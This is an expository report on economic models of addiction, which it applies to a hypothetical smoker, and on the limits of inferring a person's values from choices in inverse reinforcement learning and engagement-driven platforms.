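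Strong complementarity creates a tipping point, a level of stock at which a person smokes just enough to replace what wears off. If his stock is slightly higher, he smokes more and more until he settles at a high level, and if it is slightly lower, he gradually moves towards abstinence. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke a little for long, and how a temporary stress, such as fighting in Vietnam, can leave someone permanently addicted. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly rather than by cutting down.

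Its best-known prediction is that people consume less today if they expect higher prices later. Suppose Bob learns, in the year he loses his job, that a tax will lower the utility of smoking in year 2 by 2. Smoking in both years now gives 6 + 5 = 11, less than the 12 he gets from abstaining, so he doesn't smoke today. Someone who considered only the present year would smoke anyway. Becker and Murphy regard the response to expected prices as a major way to distinguish rational addiction from short-sighted habit.

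### Objections to rational addiction

Some addictive behaviour is hard to explain as a consistent plan. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that 70% of smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. A smoker who relapses after withdrawal has already gone through most of the discomfort of quitting. The paper also quotes a description of a heroin user who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that this was disastrous. Some people enter locked clinics because they expect cravings and want to control how they will respond, whereas a consistent planner would gain nothing by removing an option he could simply refuse.

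The theory explains treatment better than critics sometimes suggest. Becker and Murphy's full equation for the stock of past consumption includes spending to make it wear off faster, and in their model people with larger stocks spend more on this. A rational addict might therefore pay for a therapy that undid the effects of past use, but he would still have no reason to pay for a locked door that only kept him from using.

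The philosopher Jon Elster has criticised the theory along these lines in several works, including *More Than Enough* (1997), a review of a book by Becker. He argues that Becker's view of preferences is incoherent and does not fit the ambivalence of many addicts or their wish for more self-control. The economist Ole Rogeberg goes further in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). He complains that economists treat such theories as possible explanations, and even use them to judge welfare, although the theories rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions and no evidence could refute them.

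Rogeberg's charge that no evidence could refute the theory is too strong if it includes the prediction about announced prices, which could turn out to be false. The charge is more persuasive about the stock, S, which nobody measures directly. Becker and Murphy let stressful events add to S, because otherwise every teenager who had never smoked would start with the same stock of zero. That is sensible, but it lets a modeller explain almost any relapse by finding a stressful event that came before it.

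One defence of the theory is that Becker and Murphy built it to predict demand, and predicting how many cigarettes Bob will buy does not require a realistic account of what he is thinking. This is a fair defence of the demand equations, but making it means giving up the claim an assistant would need, that Bob's choices show what is good for him. Becker and Murphy also went beyond prediction and said that most addictions really are rational. In a survey of researchers who had published on the theory, 44% considered it useful for predicting total consumption and 56% thought it offered relevant insights about welfare and policy, but only 27% thought it provided evidence that addictions are a series of rational choices that maximise welfare.

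### Present bias

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Gruber and Koszegi kept the stock of past consumption and changed how the smoker weighs time. Becker and Murphy's smoker discounts the future in the way a bank calculates interest. According to *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), this is the only formula under which a person who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one will never change his mind just because both have come closer. Experiments over four decades have found that people do change their minds in this way. A common formula for such preferences is

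total utility = u₁ + β × (γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is utility now, γ is ordinary discounting, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of everything later than now.

This change can reverse the verdict on welfare without changing behaviour. Suppose two smokers, Anna and Ben, have the same year-2 utility as Bob in the table, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. Smoking in year 1 lowers each one's year-2 utility by 3, from 10 to 7. Anna has no present bias and gets 3.5 more from smoking than from abstaining in year 1, so she smokes. Ben gets only 2.5 more, but his β is 0.8, so he counts the later loss as 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and smokes too.

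The government now announces a tax that will lower the utility of smoking in year 2 by 1. The later loss from smoking in year 1 rises to 4, which Ben counts as 3.2. This is more than the immediate gain for both of them, which is 3.5 for Anna and 2.5 for Ben, so both stop smoking in year 1, before the tax takes effect. Stopping early is supposed to distinguish rational addicts from short-sighted ones, but here Anna and Ben both do it. The tax reduces Anna's total utility over the two years from 20.5 to 20 and raises Ben's from 19.5 to 20.

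A year earlier, Ben would have agreed that he should not smoke. β would then have applied equally to both years, so a gain of 2.5 would not have been worth a loss of 3. He changes his mind when year 1 arrives, without having learned anything new. Gruber and Koszegi measure his welfare without β. They conclude that cigarette taxes should reflect the harm smokers do to themselves as well as to others, whereas in the rational model only harm to others would justify a tax.

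Treating the earlier Ben's judgement as the correct one is a normative assumption, though a plausible one for cigarettes. The reason to side with him is that his judgement stays the same at every distance except the shortest. But people planning far ahead can also undervalue a pleasure because it isn't in front of them, and β would be the same if they did.

### Temptation

A present-biased person who understands himself may want to get rid of his cigarettes because he expects to smoke them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a different reason in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001): resisting is unpleasant even for someone who succeeds. They model how much a person values a menu, which is the set of options he will later choose from:

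value of menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x would be if it were the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person chooses the x that maximises the first term. In the second term, y is the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not he chooses it. If he picks something less tempting than y, the difference in temptation is the cost of self-control.

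Suppose that abstaining has a u of 5 and no temptation, and that smoking has a u of 2 and a temptation of 2. With cigarettes in the house, abstaining is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and smoking is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so Bob abstains. With no cigarettes in the house, he would get 5. He would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to get rid of cigarettes he wasn't going to smoke. A present-biased person who was sure he would abstain would not sacrifice any utility to get rid of them.

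If the temptation rises to 4, abstaining is worth only 1 and Bob smokes. Talking him into resisting would lower his value from 2 to 1. A tax could do the same if it lowered the u of smoking by 2 and left the temptation unchanged, because he would then stop smoking. Taking the cigarettes away would raise his value to 5. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Harmful Addiction* (2007), taxes on drugs also reduce welfare, while prohibition may increase it. The result depends on the tax leaving the temptation as strong as before, and an expensive cigarette may well be less tempting than a cheap one.

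In this model, welfare is the value of the menu, taking into account the effort of resisting temptation. As in rational addiction, a smoker makes the best choice from the menu he has, but that choice does not show which menu he would prefer. An observer could learn that only by watching him choose between menus, such as when he decides whether to keep cigarettes in the house.

### Models with two selves

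Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, describe a person as a planner who cares about his whole life and a series of doers who each care only about the present. The planner can influence a doer by making indulgence feel bad, or can set rules that limit what the doer is able to choose. In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine analysed a similar relationship as a game between a long-run self and short-run selves. In the simplest version, the value of an action is

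utility now + value of the future − λ × (highest utility available now − utility now)

The last term is the cost of restraint, which is λ for each unit of immediate pleasure that the short-run self has to give up.

Suppose a cigarette gives Bob 4 now and −5 later, while abstaining gives him 0. Smoking is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and abstaining is worth 0 − 4λ = −4λ. If λ is 0.2, abstaining is worth −0.8 and he abstains. If he is tired and λ rises to 0.5, abstaining is worth −2 and he smokes, though he still values smoking at −1.

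This is the temptation model in another form, with λ times the immediate utility in place of v, so the two make the same predictions about what Bob will smoke and what he will keep in the house. But temptation here comes from immediate utility, so a tax that Bob pays when he lights up weakens the temptation. With a λ of 0.5, a tax that reduced the pleasure of a cigarette from 4 to 1 would make abstaining worth −0.5, leaving Bob better off than when he smoked untaxed. His welfare here is the long-run self's total utility minus the disutility of restraint.

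The short-run self in this model has no tastes of its own, because the long-run self cares about the same pleasures and also about later ones. Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, lets the selves disagree more deeply. A cold self has utility u and a hot self has utility v, and a cue of intensity θ gives the hot self a weight of φ(θ) between 0 and 1:

utility given the cue = (1 − φ(θ)) × u + φ(θ) × v

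Suppose Bob's cold self gives abstaining a score of 5 and smoking a score of 2, while his hot self gives abstaining 1 and smoking 8. If a faint smell of smoke gives the hot self a weight of 0.2, abstaining scores higher overall, at 4.2 to 3.2. If a colleague then lights up beside him and the weight rises to 0.5, smoking scores higher, at 5 to 3.

Pennesi offers two standards for judging whether Bob then does well or badly, the cold self's utility and the combined utility, and does not choose between them. Smoking leaves Bob 3 units worse off by the cold self's utility but 2 units better off by the combined utility. A cigarette advertisement that stirred up the hot self would always be harmful by the cold self's standard, but not necessarily by the combined one. Observing Bob's smoking could not show which standard is right, because both use the same account of why he smokes.

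An observer may also misread differences between people. Pollay and colleagues estimated in 1996 that teenagers are about three times as responsive to cigarette advertising as adults. Pennesi points out that this follows only if teenagers and adults have the same hot and cold preferences. Teenagers might be no more sensitive to the cue, but like the advertised brand more when they are in a hot state.

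### Cue-triggered mistakes

A cue can affect consumption without causing a mistake. In a model by David Laibson (2001), summarised by Pennesi, past consumption shapes a separate bodily process for each cue, and that process operates only when the cue is present. If a person repeatedly smokes in the presence of a cue, the cue makes smoking worth more to him. On this view, flight attendants who start to crave a cigarette as the plane comes in to land may get more from smoking then. Cue-dependent craving alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is acting against his preferences.

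Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from three premises: addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. In their model, a person in the cold mode chooses what he prefers, but a cue may put him in a hot mode, in which he uses the drug whatever his preferences are.

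Bernheim and Rangel explain the mistake by the difference between wanting and liking. In monkeys that have learned to expect a reward after a cue, dopamine neurons fire at the cue, and more strongly if the reward is larger. Bernheim and Rangel therefore think the dopamine system forecasts pleasure. Normally, the pleasure a person then feels corrects the forecast. An addictive drug acts on this system directly, so the brain learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug will give. As evidence that pleasure comes from a separate system, they cite the experiments on rats' facial reactions. They add that a dopamine blocker did not reduce the pleasure that users of amphetamine and nicotine reported from these drugs.

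What Robinson and Berridge call wanting is not quite an exaggerated forecast of pleasure. The salt-hungry rats gnawed a lever that had only ever predicted a disgusting taste, which a forecast learned from past pleasure cannot explain. An exaggerated forecast is a mistake because it predicts more pleasure than the smoker gets. If wanting is instead a pull that contains no forecast, anyone who calls smoking a mistake needs another reason, such as the smoker's own calm judgement that he should not smoke. The formal model works with either account of the brain, since it requires only that a hot mode exists.

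In that model, a person is in one of several addictive states, s. Using the drug moves him up a state and abstaining moves him down. Apart from adjustments for the lowest and highest states, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max { u + p × b + γ × [(1 − p) × V(s − 1) + p × V(s + 1)] }

Here u is the enjoyment of a way of life, b is the extra pleasure from the drug, γ is the discount factor, and p is the probability of using. In the cold mode, the person has four options. He can live as he likes and plan to use, in which case p is 1. He can try not to use, either while living as he likes or while avoiding places with cues, and p is then the chance that a cue sets off the hot mode. Or he can enter rehabilitation, where p is 0.

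Suppose that smoking tonight would give Bob 3 units of pleasure, that γ is 0.9, and that V is 50 one state down and 45 one state up. Smoking would lower his discounted future value by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, a net loss of 1.5, so he plans not to smoke. An evening at the bar is worth 10 and carries a 60% chance of the hot mode, while an evening at home is worth 9 and carries a 20% chance. Staying at home would reduce his expected loss from smoking by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 but reduce his enjoyment by 1, so he goes to the bar, and smokes there on three nights out of five. In this example he accepts the risk because he values the company, and his choice to go isn't evidence that he values smoking.

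Other daily smokers in the model smoke by choice. The appendix to the 2004 article contains a proof that if planning to use in every state is the best policy for somebody, it would still be the best policy if cues had no effect on him, so removing cues would not help him. But if a cue could make someone use in even one state where he would rather not, he would be better off in that state if cues had no effect on him.

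The model also includes what Bernheim and Rangel call resignation. Someone in a highly addictive state may plan to use because abstaining today is worth little if a cue will probably make him relapse before he recovers. Bernheim and Rangel prove that making cues more likely to trigger use can widen the range of states in which resignation occurs but cannot narrow it. Steinhardt and Evans suggested that Bob might smoke because he thinks he would relapse anyway. If so, his choice to smoke is deliberate, and may be the right one given the relapses he expects. But if an assistant made those relapses less likely, he might choose differently without any change in what he values.

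Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person is a single self with the same preferences in hot and cold modes, and that his brain sometimes fails to act on them. Their model measures his welfare by those preferences, and it counts the pleasure of a cigarette he smokes by mistake as well as the harm.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore disagree with Gruber and Koszegi about taxes. In their model, someone in the hot mode buys cigarettes at any price, so a tax does not prevent the mistake and leaves him less to spend on other things. People in more addictive states also tend to earn less, so the tax takes money from them when they need it most. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that taxes do more harm than good in some circumstances, and they see more promise in limiting advertising, spreading cues that discourage use, and helping people to control themselves without forcing them. Their argument is weaker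 if price still has some effect in the hot mode. Robinson and Berridge's account of wanting allows for such an effect, and Heishman and colleagues' experiment with morphine and money suggests that it exists.

To apply the model to a real smoker, an observer has to know which of the smoker's cigarettes were mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel admit that choices alone cannot show when a person is choosing what he prefers. They suggest that precommitment, signs of arousal and reported feelings could help. Precommitment is the most useful, since a man who, while calm, has himself locked in a clinic presumably does not trust his later choices. But people with present bias or strong temptations would do the same, so precommitment shows that he wants protection but not what he wants protection from. Arousal could mark when a cue takes effect, though a man may also be excited about something he has good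 reason to do. The clearest evidence is a smoker saying, as he lights up, that he is making a mistake, but Bob has never said this.

### One smoker in six models

Bob's refusal of a cure is more informative than his daily smoking. Although he appears to like his life as it is, rational addiction does not easily explain the refusal. If smoking is harmful in Becker and Murphy's sense, a rational addict should accept a free treatment that wiped out the effects of past smoking, unless it would also take away his enjoyment of cigarettes. The treatment would benefit him even if he meant to carry on smoking. In the two-year example, it would raise his utility from 7 to 9 if he still smoked in year 2, and to 10 if he did not. A present-biased smoker might keep putting the treatment off if it took some effort, and a resigned smoker might refuse it because he did not believe it would last. If Bob is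 in denial about the harm, none of these models describes him well, because they assume that he knows what smoking does to him.

The table applies the models to a man who smokes every day and has not said why.

| Model | Why he smokes today | Whether he would want his cigarettes gone | What a tax would do to him | What counts as good for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction (Becker and Murphy) | Past smoking has made a cigarette worth its full price | No, he could simply refuse them | Make him worse off | What he chooses |
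| Present bias (Gruber and Koszegi) | He gives later harm too little weight | Yes, if he foresees his own choice | Possibly make him better off | The plan he would make in advance |
| Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) | Resisting would cost him more than giving in | Yes, and he might even if he could resist | Make him worse off, unless it weakens the temptation | The menu he would choose, counting the cost of resisting |
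| Long-run and short-run selves (Fudenberg and Levine) | Restraint costs too much today | Yes | Help him if it weakens the temptation enough | The long-run self's total, minus the cost of restraint |
| Hot and cold selves (Pennesi) | A cue has given the hot self more weight | The cold self would | Depends on which standard applies | The cold self's utility, or the combined utility |
| Cue-triggered mistakes (Bernheim and Rangel) | A cue set off the hot mode, or he smokes by choice, perhaps because he is resigned | Yes, if he smokes by mistake | Possibly make him poorer without stopping him | The preferences he acts on in the cold mode |

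## What choices alone can tell an algorithm

The economic models predict what a person will do from what he values. An AI that sees only Bob's choices has to work in the opposite direction and infer both what he values and how he turns that into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices alone cannot determine both. They assume that the AI already knows a person's policy, a complete list of what he would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, so watching him for longer would not help.

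### One behaviour, many explanations

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if together they produce it exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour, any reward function can be made compatible by pairing it with some planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

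Take a man who smokes whenever he meets a cue and abstains at all other times. At least three pairs explain him perfectly.

| Pair | Reward for what he does | Reward for the alternative | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smoke at a cue and otherwise abstain, whatever the rewards |

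In the rational pair, he values smoking when there is a cue. In the anti-rational pair, each of those cigarettes makes him worse off, and he smokes it for that reason. In the indifferent pair, he values nothing and smokes by reflex, as Guthrie did when he lit a cigarette after his apple. The three men would always behave the same way, but an assistant should bring cigarettes to the first, keep them from the second and do neither for the third.

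This uncertainty can lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about regret, which is the gap between the best result an AI could have achieved and the result it got. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. The AI cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

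### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would solve the AI's problem. They measured each pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A programmer who has the behaviour can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines of code. The indifferent pair needs only a reward of zero. The rational pair needs a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the man does, and a loop that picks the action with the largest reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

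A sensible account of a smoker would be longer, because it would have to state how strong his cravings are, when they mislead him and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would need such details for every bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and the same person may change his mind. An account that reflects one set of these judgements must contain information that the behaviour does not.

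Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and call it a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, preferring simpler accounts has another problem. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. So every sensible account of what Bob values has an almost equally simple counterpart in which he values the opposite.

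Program length also depends on the programming language. A designer could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account, but she would have to know that account already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

We assume that people mostly pursue what they value, and this normative assumption is so widely shared that a designer can safely build it in. It rules out the anti-rational pair, in which smokers set out to do whatever they value least. But it is not enough for addiction, where the question is whether smoking is an exception to the rule. Choosing between two theories is harder when both treat the smoker as a fairly sensible person.

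### Two theories of the same smoker

Imagine a man who smokes on 80% of the days when he meets a cue and on 20% of the days when he does not. With only two options, and abstaining worth 0, the near-rational planner from the start of this report becomes the logistic rule:

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

where u is the utility of smoking. A utility of 1.386 gives a probability of 0.8, and a utility of −1.386 gives 0.2.

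According to Theory A, the cue changes his tastes. Smoking is worth −1.386 to him on a day without a cue and +1.386 on a day with one. Theory A is close to Laibson's model of cues.

In Theory B, smoking is worth −1.386 every day, but a cue makes him smoke with a probability of 0.75 whatever he prefers. On the remaining quarter of cue days he chooses freely and smokes a fifth of the time, so his probability of smoking on a cue day is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is a simple version of Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode.

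Both theories fit the smoker's behaviour exactly and assign the same probability to any record of it. By Bayes' rule, even a million days of observations would not change their relative odds, which depend entirely on the designer's prior. The difference matters because a friend who brings him cigarettes on a cue day helps him if his tastes have changed but harms him if the cue is forcing him to smoke.

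### An offer made in advance

A different kind of choice can distinguish the two theories. Suppose the man knows he will meet a cue tomorrow, and someone offers today to remove it for a price.

How much he would pay depends on what the randomness in the logistic rule represents. It may mean that he gets more from a cigarette on some days than on others, for reasons the observer cannot see. If so, the freedom to choose is worth something to him, because he smokes mainly on the days when a cigarette suits him. A day on which he chooses freely is worth ln(1 + e^u), which is 0.22 when u is −1.386 and 1.61 when u is 1.386.

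If the cue changes his tastes, it raises the value of his day from 0.22 to 1.61. He will refuse to pay for its removal, and would want at least 1.39 in compensation for losing it. If the cue forces him to smoke, each forced cigarette gives him −1.39 on average instead of the 0.22 he would have had from choosing freely, a loss of 1.61. The chance of this is 0.75, so he will pay up to 0.75 × 1.61 = 1.21. (If the randomness consists of mistakes instead, removing the cue merely cuts his smoking from 80% to 20% of such days, and he will pay up to 0.6 × 1.386 = 0.83.)

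A smoker who pays to avoid a cue isn't necessarily forced to smoke by it. Suppose the cue makes abstaining unpleasant, so that abstaining is worth −2.77, while smoking is still worth −1.39. The difference is again 1.386, so he smokes on 80% of cue days. This is a theory of costly temptation, like Gul and Pesendorfer's. Every cigarette he smokes is the better option at the time, but he would pay up to 1.39 to avoid the cue.

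A smoker's refusal to pay to remove the cue doesn't show that he values smoking either. The cue may force him to smoke without his realizing it, so he expects to choose freely tomorrow. He will then see no benefit in removing the cue and will pay nothing.

Further offers can separate some of these cases. One is to take away tomorrow's cigarettes and leave the cue in place.

| Theory | To have the cue removed | To have the cigarettes removed but not the cue |
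|---|---|---|
| The cue changes his tastes | Wants 1.39 in compensation | Wants 1.61 in compensation |
| The cue forces him, and he knows it | Pays up to 1.21 | Pays up to 0.98 |
| The cue forces him, and he does not know it | Pays nothing | Wants 0.22 in compensation |
| The cue makes abstaining unpleasant | Pays up to 1.39 | Wants 1.61 in compensation |

The last entry assumes that the craving continues when there is nothing to smoke. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model the temptation disappears with the cigarettes, so he would also pay to have them removed. The table also suggests that offering each man a small sum to let someone remove the cue could distinguish the man who is unaware of his weakness from the man whose tastes change. The unaware man should accept, because he thinks the cue makes no difference, while the other should refuse anything less than 1.39.

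Even these offers do not establish which of his choices expresses what he values. Suppose his tastes change with the cue, but when he plans ahead he judges tomorrow's cigarette by today's tastes. He will pay up to 0.83 to remove the cue, the same as a man forced by the cue would pay if the randomness in his choices is due to mistakes. The two men make the same choices every day and accept the same offer in advance. But the man whose tastes change gets something from the cigarettes he smokes on cue days, and his calm decision to prevent them rests on a bad forecast. Treating the advance choice as a man's true view is therefore a normative assumption, as it was for Ben, the present-biased smoker.

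### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that considers several planners at once and looks for signs of temptation in what a person does. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. Like Gruber and Koszegi's β, this can make him change his mind as a reward comes closer.

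The model contains two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive agent assumes that its preferences will stay the same, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that they will change. Evans and colleagues placed both on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop, and gave each restaurant an immediate utility and a delayed one.

Suppose that k is 1, that a donut gives 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and that the café gives 2 on arrival and 4 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 6 and the donut 2. An agent who starts three steps from the donut shop and four from the café values the donut at 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 and the café at 2/5 + 4/6 = 1.07, so he sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, he values the donut at 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, now one step away, at 2/2 + 4/3 = 2.33. A naive agent takes this route and buys the donut.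 A sophisticated agent takes another street if the detour adds no more than two steps.

An observer can learn more from these routes than from a count of meals. Someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who did not care about the café would not have walked round the block to reach it. The algorithm starts with a prior over the agent's utilities, beliefs, noise, discount rate and type (naive, sophisticated or not hyperbolic at all) and updates all of them together. The agent who ate two donuts and one café lunch had taken such a detour to reach the café, which is why the algorithm could give a probability of 0.59 that he preferred it. The figure rises if the designer makes very noisy behaviour less probable in the prior, so it depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the three lunches.

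Evans and colleagues then showed the same three episodes to 50 people, of whom 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. They take this as support for the model, but 54% of 50 is 27 people, and if everyone had guessed at random, 27 or more would have chosen the café about one time in three. They report a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, but 7 points is only one standard error (√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07), so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68% and includes an even split. The result does show that people do not simply assume that a person prefers whatever he chose most often, since roughly half of them did not.

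Two other experiments show when people explain choices by temptation. In one, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent preferred the café. They then rated temptation as the best explanation when he ended up at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for a detour. In the other, 71 people had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the agent held a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer branch was open, or that he liked one donut shop better. People readily saw temptation once they knew what the agent preferred, but an AI would still be trying to infer that preference.

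Bob's choices give an algorithm of this kind little evidence. He never sets off for somewhere smoke-free and gives in on the way, and he never takes a detour. The naive agent is the closest match for a smoker who doesn't recognise his weakness, but even that agent started walking towards the café.

### Learning the planner from data

Hyperbolic discounting is only one of many human biases, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one can infer badly mistaken values. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by having a neural network learn the planner from examples of behaviour.

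Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an algorithm can't infer both what a person wants and how they plan from behavior alone, without further assumptions. "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. It then adds one of two assumptions: either the AI knows what the person was trying to achieve in some of the tasks, or the person plans close to optimally. When it assumes near-optimal planning, it first trains a neural network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts the network to fit the data.

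The "people" were simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others discounted future rewards hyperbolically or were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisier version. To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned perfectly for the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

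| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the planner thus worked better than assuming one, but the network planned imprecisely. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86–87% for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

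Another of their results matters more for addiction. When they trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the method earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, but it was better at predicting what the agents would do on new grids. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. It earned the same 2.6% for every type of agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the agent. The planner seems to have accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, much as in the indifferent pair in the smoker's table. A designer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one whose inferred rewards revealed almost nothing about the agents' goals.

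Shah and colleagues' assumptions would be hard to defend for a smoker. If a cue puts him in a hot mode, he plans differently in similar situations, such as the same kitchen with and without an ashtray. An AI might learn how he plans from tasks where his aims are obvious, such as catching a train, but that would reveal little about how he acts when someone offers him a cigarette. Assuming that he is close to optimal comes close to assuming that he values what he smokes.

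### How small errors in the planner spread

Any planner that a designer writes or a network learns will be slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human data differ observably from data the standard planners generate, and examines whether a mostly accurate planner yields a mostly accurate reward function.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that an algorithm inferring a person's values from choices can't be guaranteed to get them nearly right if some of its assumptions are slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible policies in the same order. If the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about how actions lead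 to outcomes, the reward function it infers can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as a very large error. Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are doesn't cause this error, because it changes how strong the preferences seem but not their order.

A tiny error in the observer's model can matter. Suppose a man is indifferent between smoking and abstaining, and gives tomorrow's outcomes 0.90 of the weight of today's, but the observer believes he gives them 0.91. One reward function that fits his indifference under the observer's model assigns a cigarette no value on either day. Another assigns it 1,000 units of pleasure today and a loss of 1,099 tomorrow, since 0.91 × 1,099 is almost exactly 1,000. If the observer chooses the second, the man's true weight of 0.90 implies that he gains 1,000 − 0.90 × 1,099, or about 11 units, from every cigarette. Smoking would then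 attract him powerfully, although he is in fact indifferent to it.

This is a worst case, and an observer could avoid it by assuming that no cigarette is worth 1,000 units to anyone. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one stays within the limits. But addiction usually brings pleasure now and harm later, so errors about discounting are especially likely to matter there.

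Knowing exactly how someone discounts would not solve the problem either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the observer knows the person's type of discounting (naive hyperbolic, for instance) and his discount rate, and has unlimited data from one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, the observer still cannot infer the reward function precisely enough to determine what the person would do if he discounted in the ordinary, exponential way. Gruber and Koszegi's welfare standard, which leaves out present bias, requires this information.

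A smoker who discounts the future hyperbolically might give tomorrow half the weight of today. A cigarette that brings him 2 units of pleasure now and 1.2 of harm tomorrow is then worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 to him. One that brings 10 units of pleasure and 17.2 of harm is also worth 10 − 8.6 = 1.4. Under the logistic rule, he smokes about 80% of the time in either case. With harm at full weight, each cigarette leaves him 0.8 units better off in the first case and 7.2 worse off in the second.

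An advance choice can again help. If he has to decide today whether to smoke tomorrow, the pleasure has a weight of 1/2 and the harm, which comes a day after the pleasure, has a weight of 1/3. He then values tomorrow's cigarette at +0.6 in the mild case and −0.7 in the severe one, so he would decide against it only in the severe case. But this works only if the observer assumes that a cigarette brings the same pleasure and harm whichever day he smokes it. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows a reward function to value every action differently in every situation, and unless that is limited, the ambiguity returns.

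### Impulse and reflection on platforms

Social media companies face the same problem on a much larger scale, since they decide what to show people mainly from what people click and watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference.

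Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. After each post or video, it moves the user on to the next item with fixed probability p, whatever he would prefer on reflection. System 2 is reflective. It decides whether to visit the platform and, whenever system 1 is inactive, whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still values further items with probability q. Once it stops valuing them, each one only uses up time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

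If system 2 always stays until it has had enough, the average visit contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. Suppose a wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user and the time spent on any item is worth 1 elsewhere. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, he sees five wanted items and one unwanted one on average, and gains 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 units.

The platform could lengthen his visit to seven items with better content, which might raise the number of wanted items to six and his gain to 2. It could also use more compulsive content, which might raise p to 2/3, leaving five wanted items and two unwanted ones and cutting his gain to 0.5. A platform that measures only the length of visits would record the same success in both cases. If it then raised p to 0.75, the unwanted items would rise to three and his gain would fall to −0.5. System 2 would foresee this and stop visiting. This is how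 Kleinberg and colleagues explain why heavy users suddenly quit after their engagement has risen steadily.

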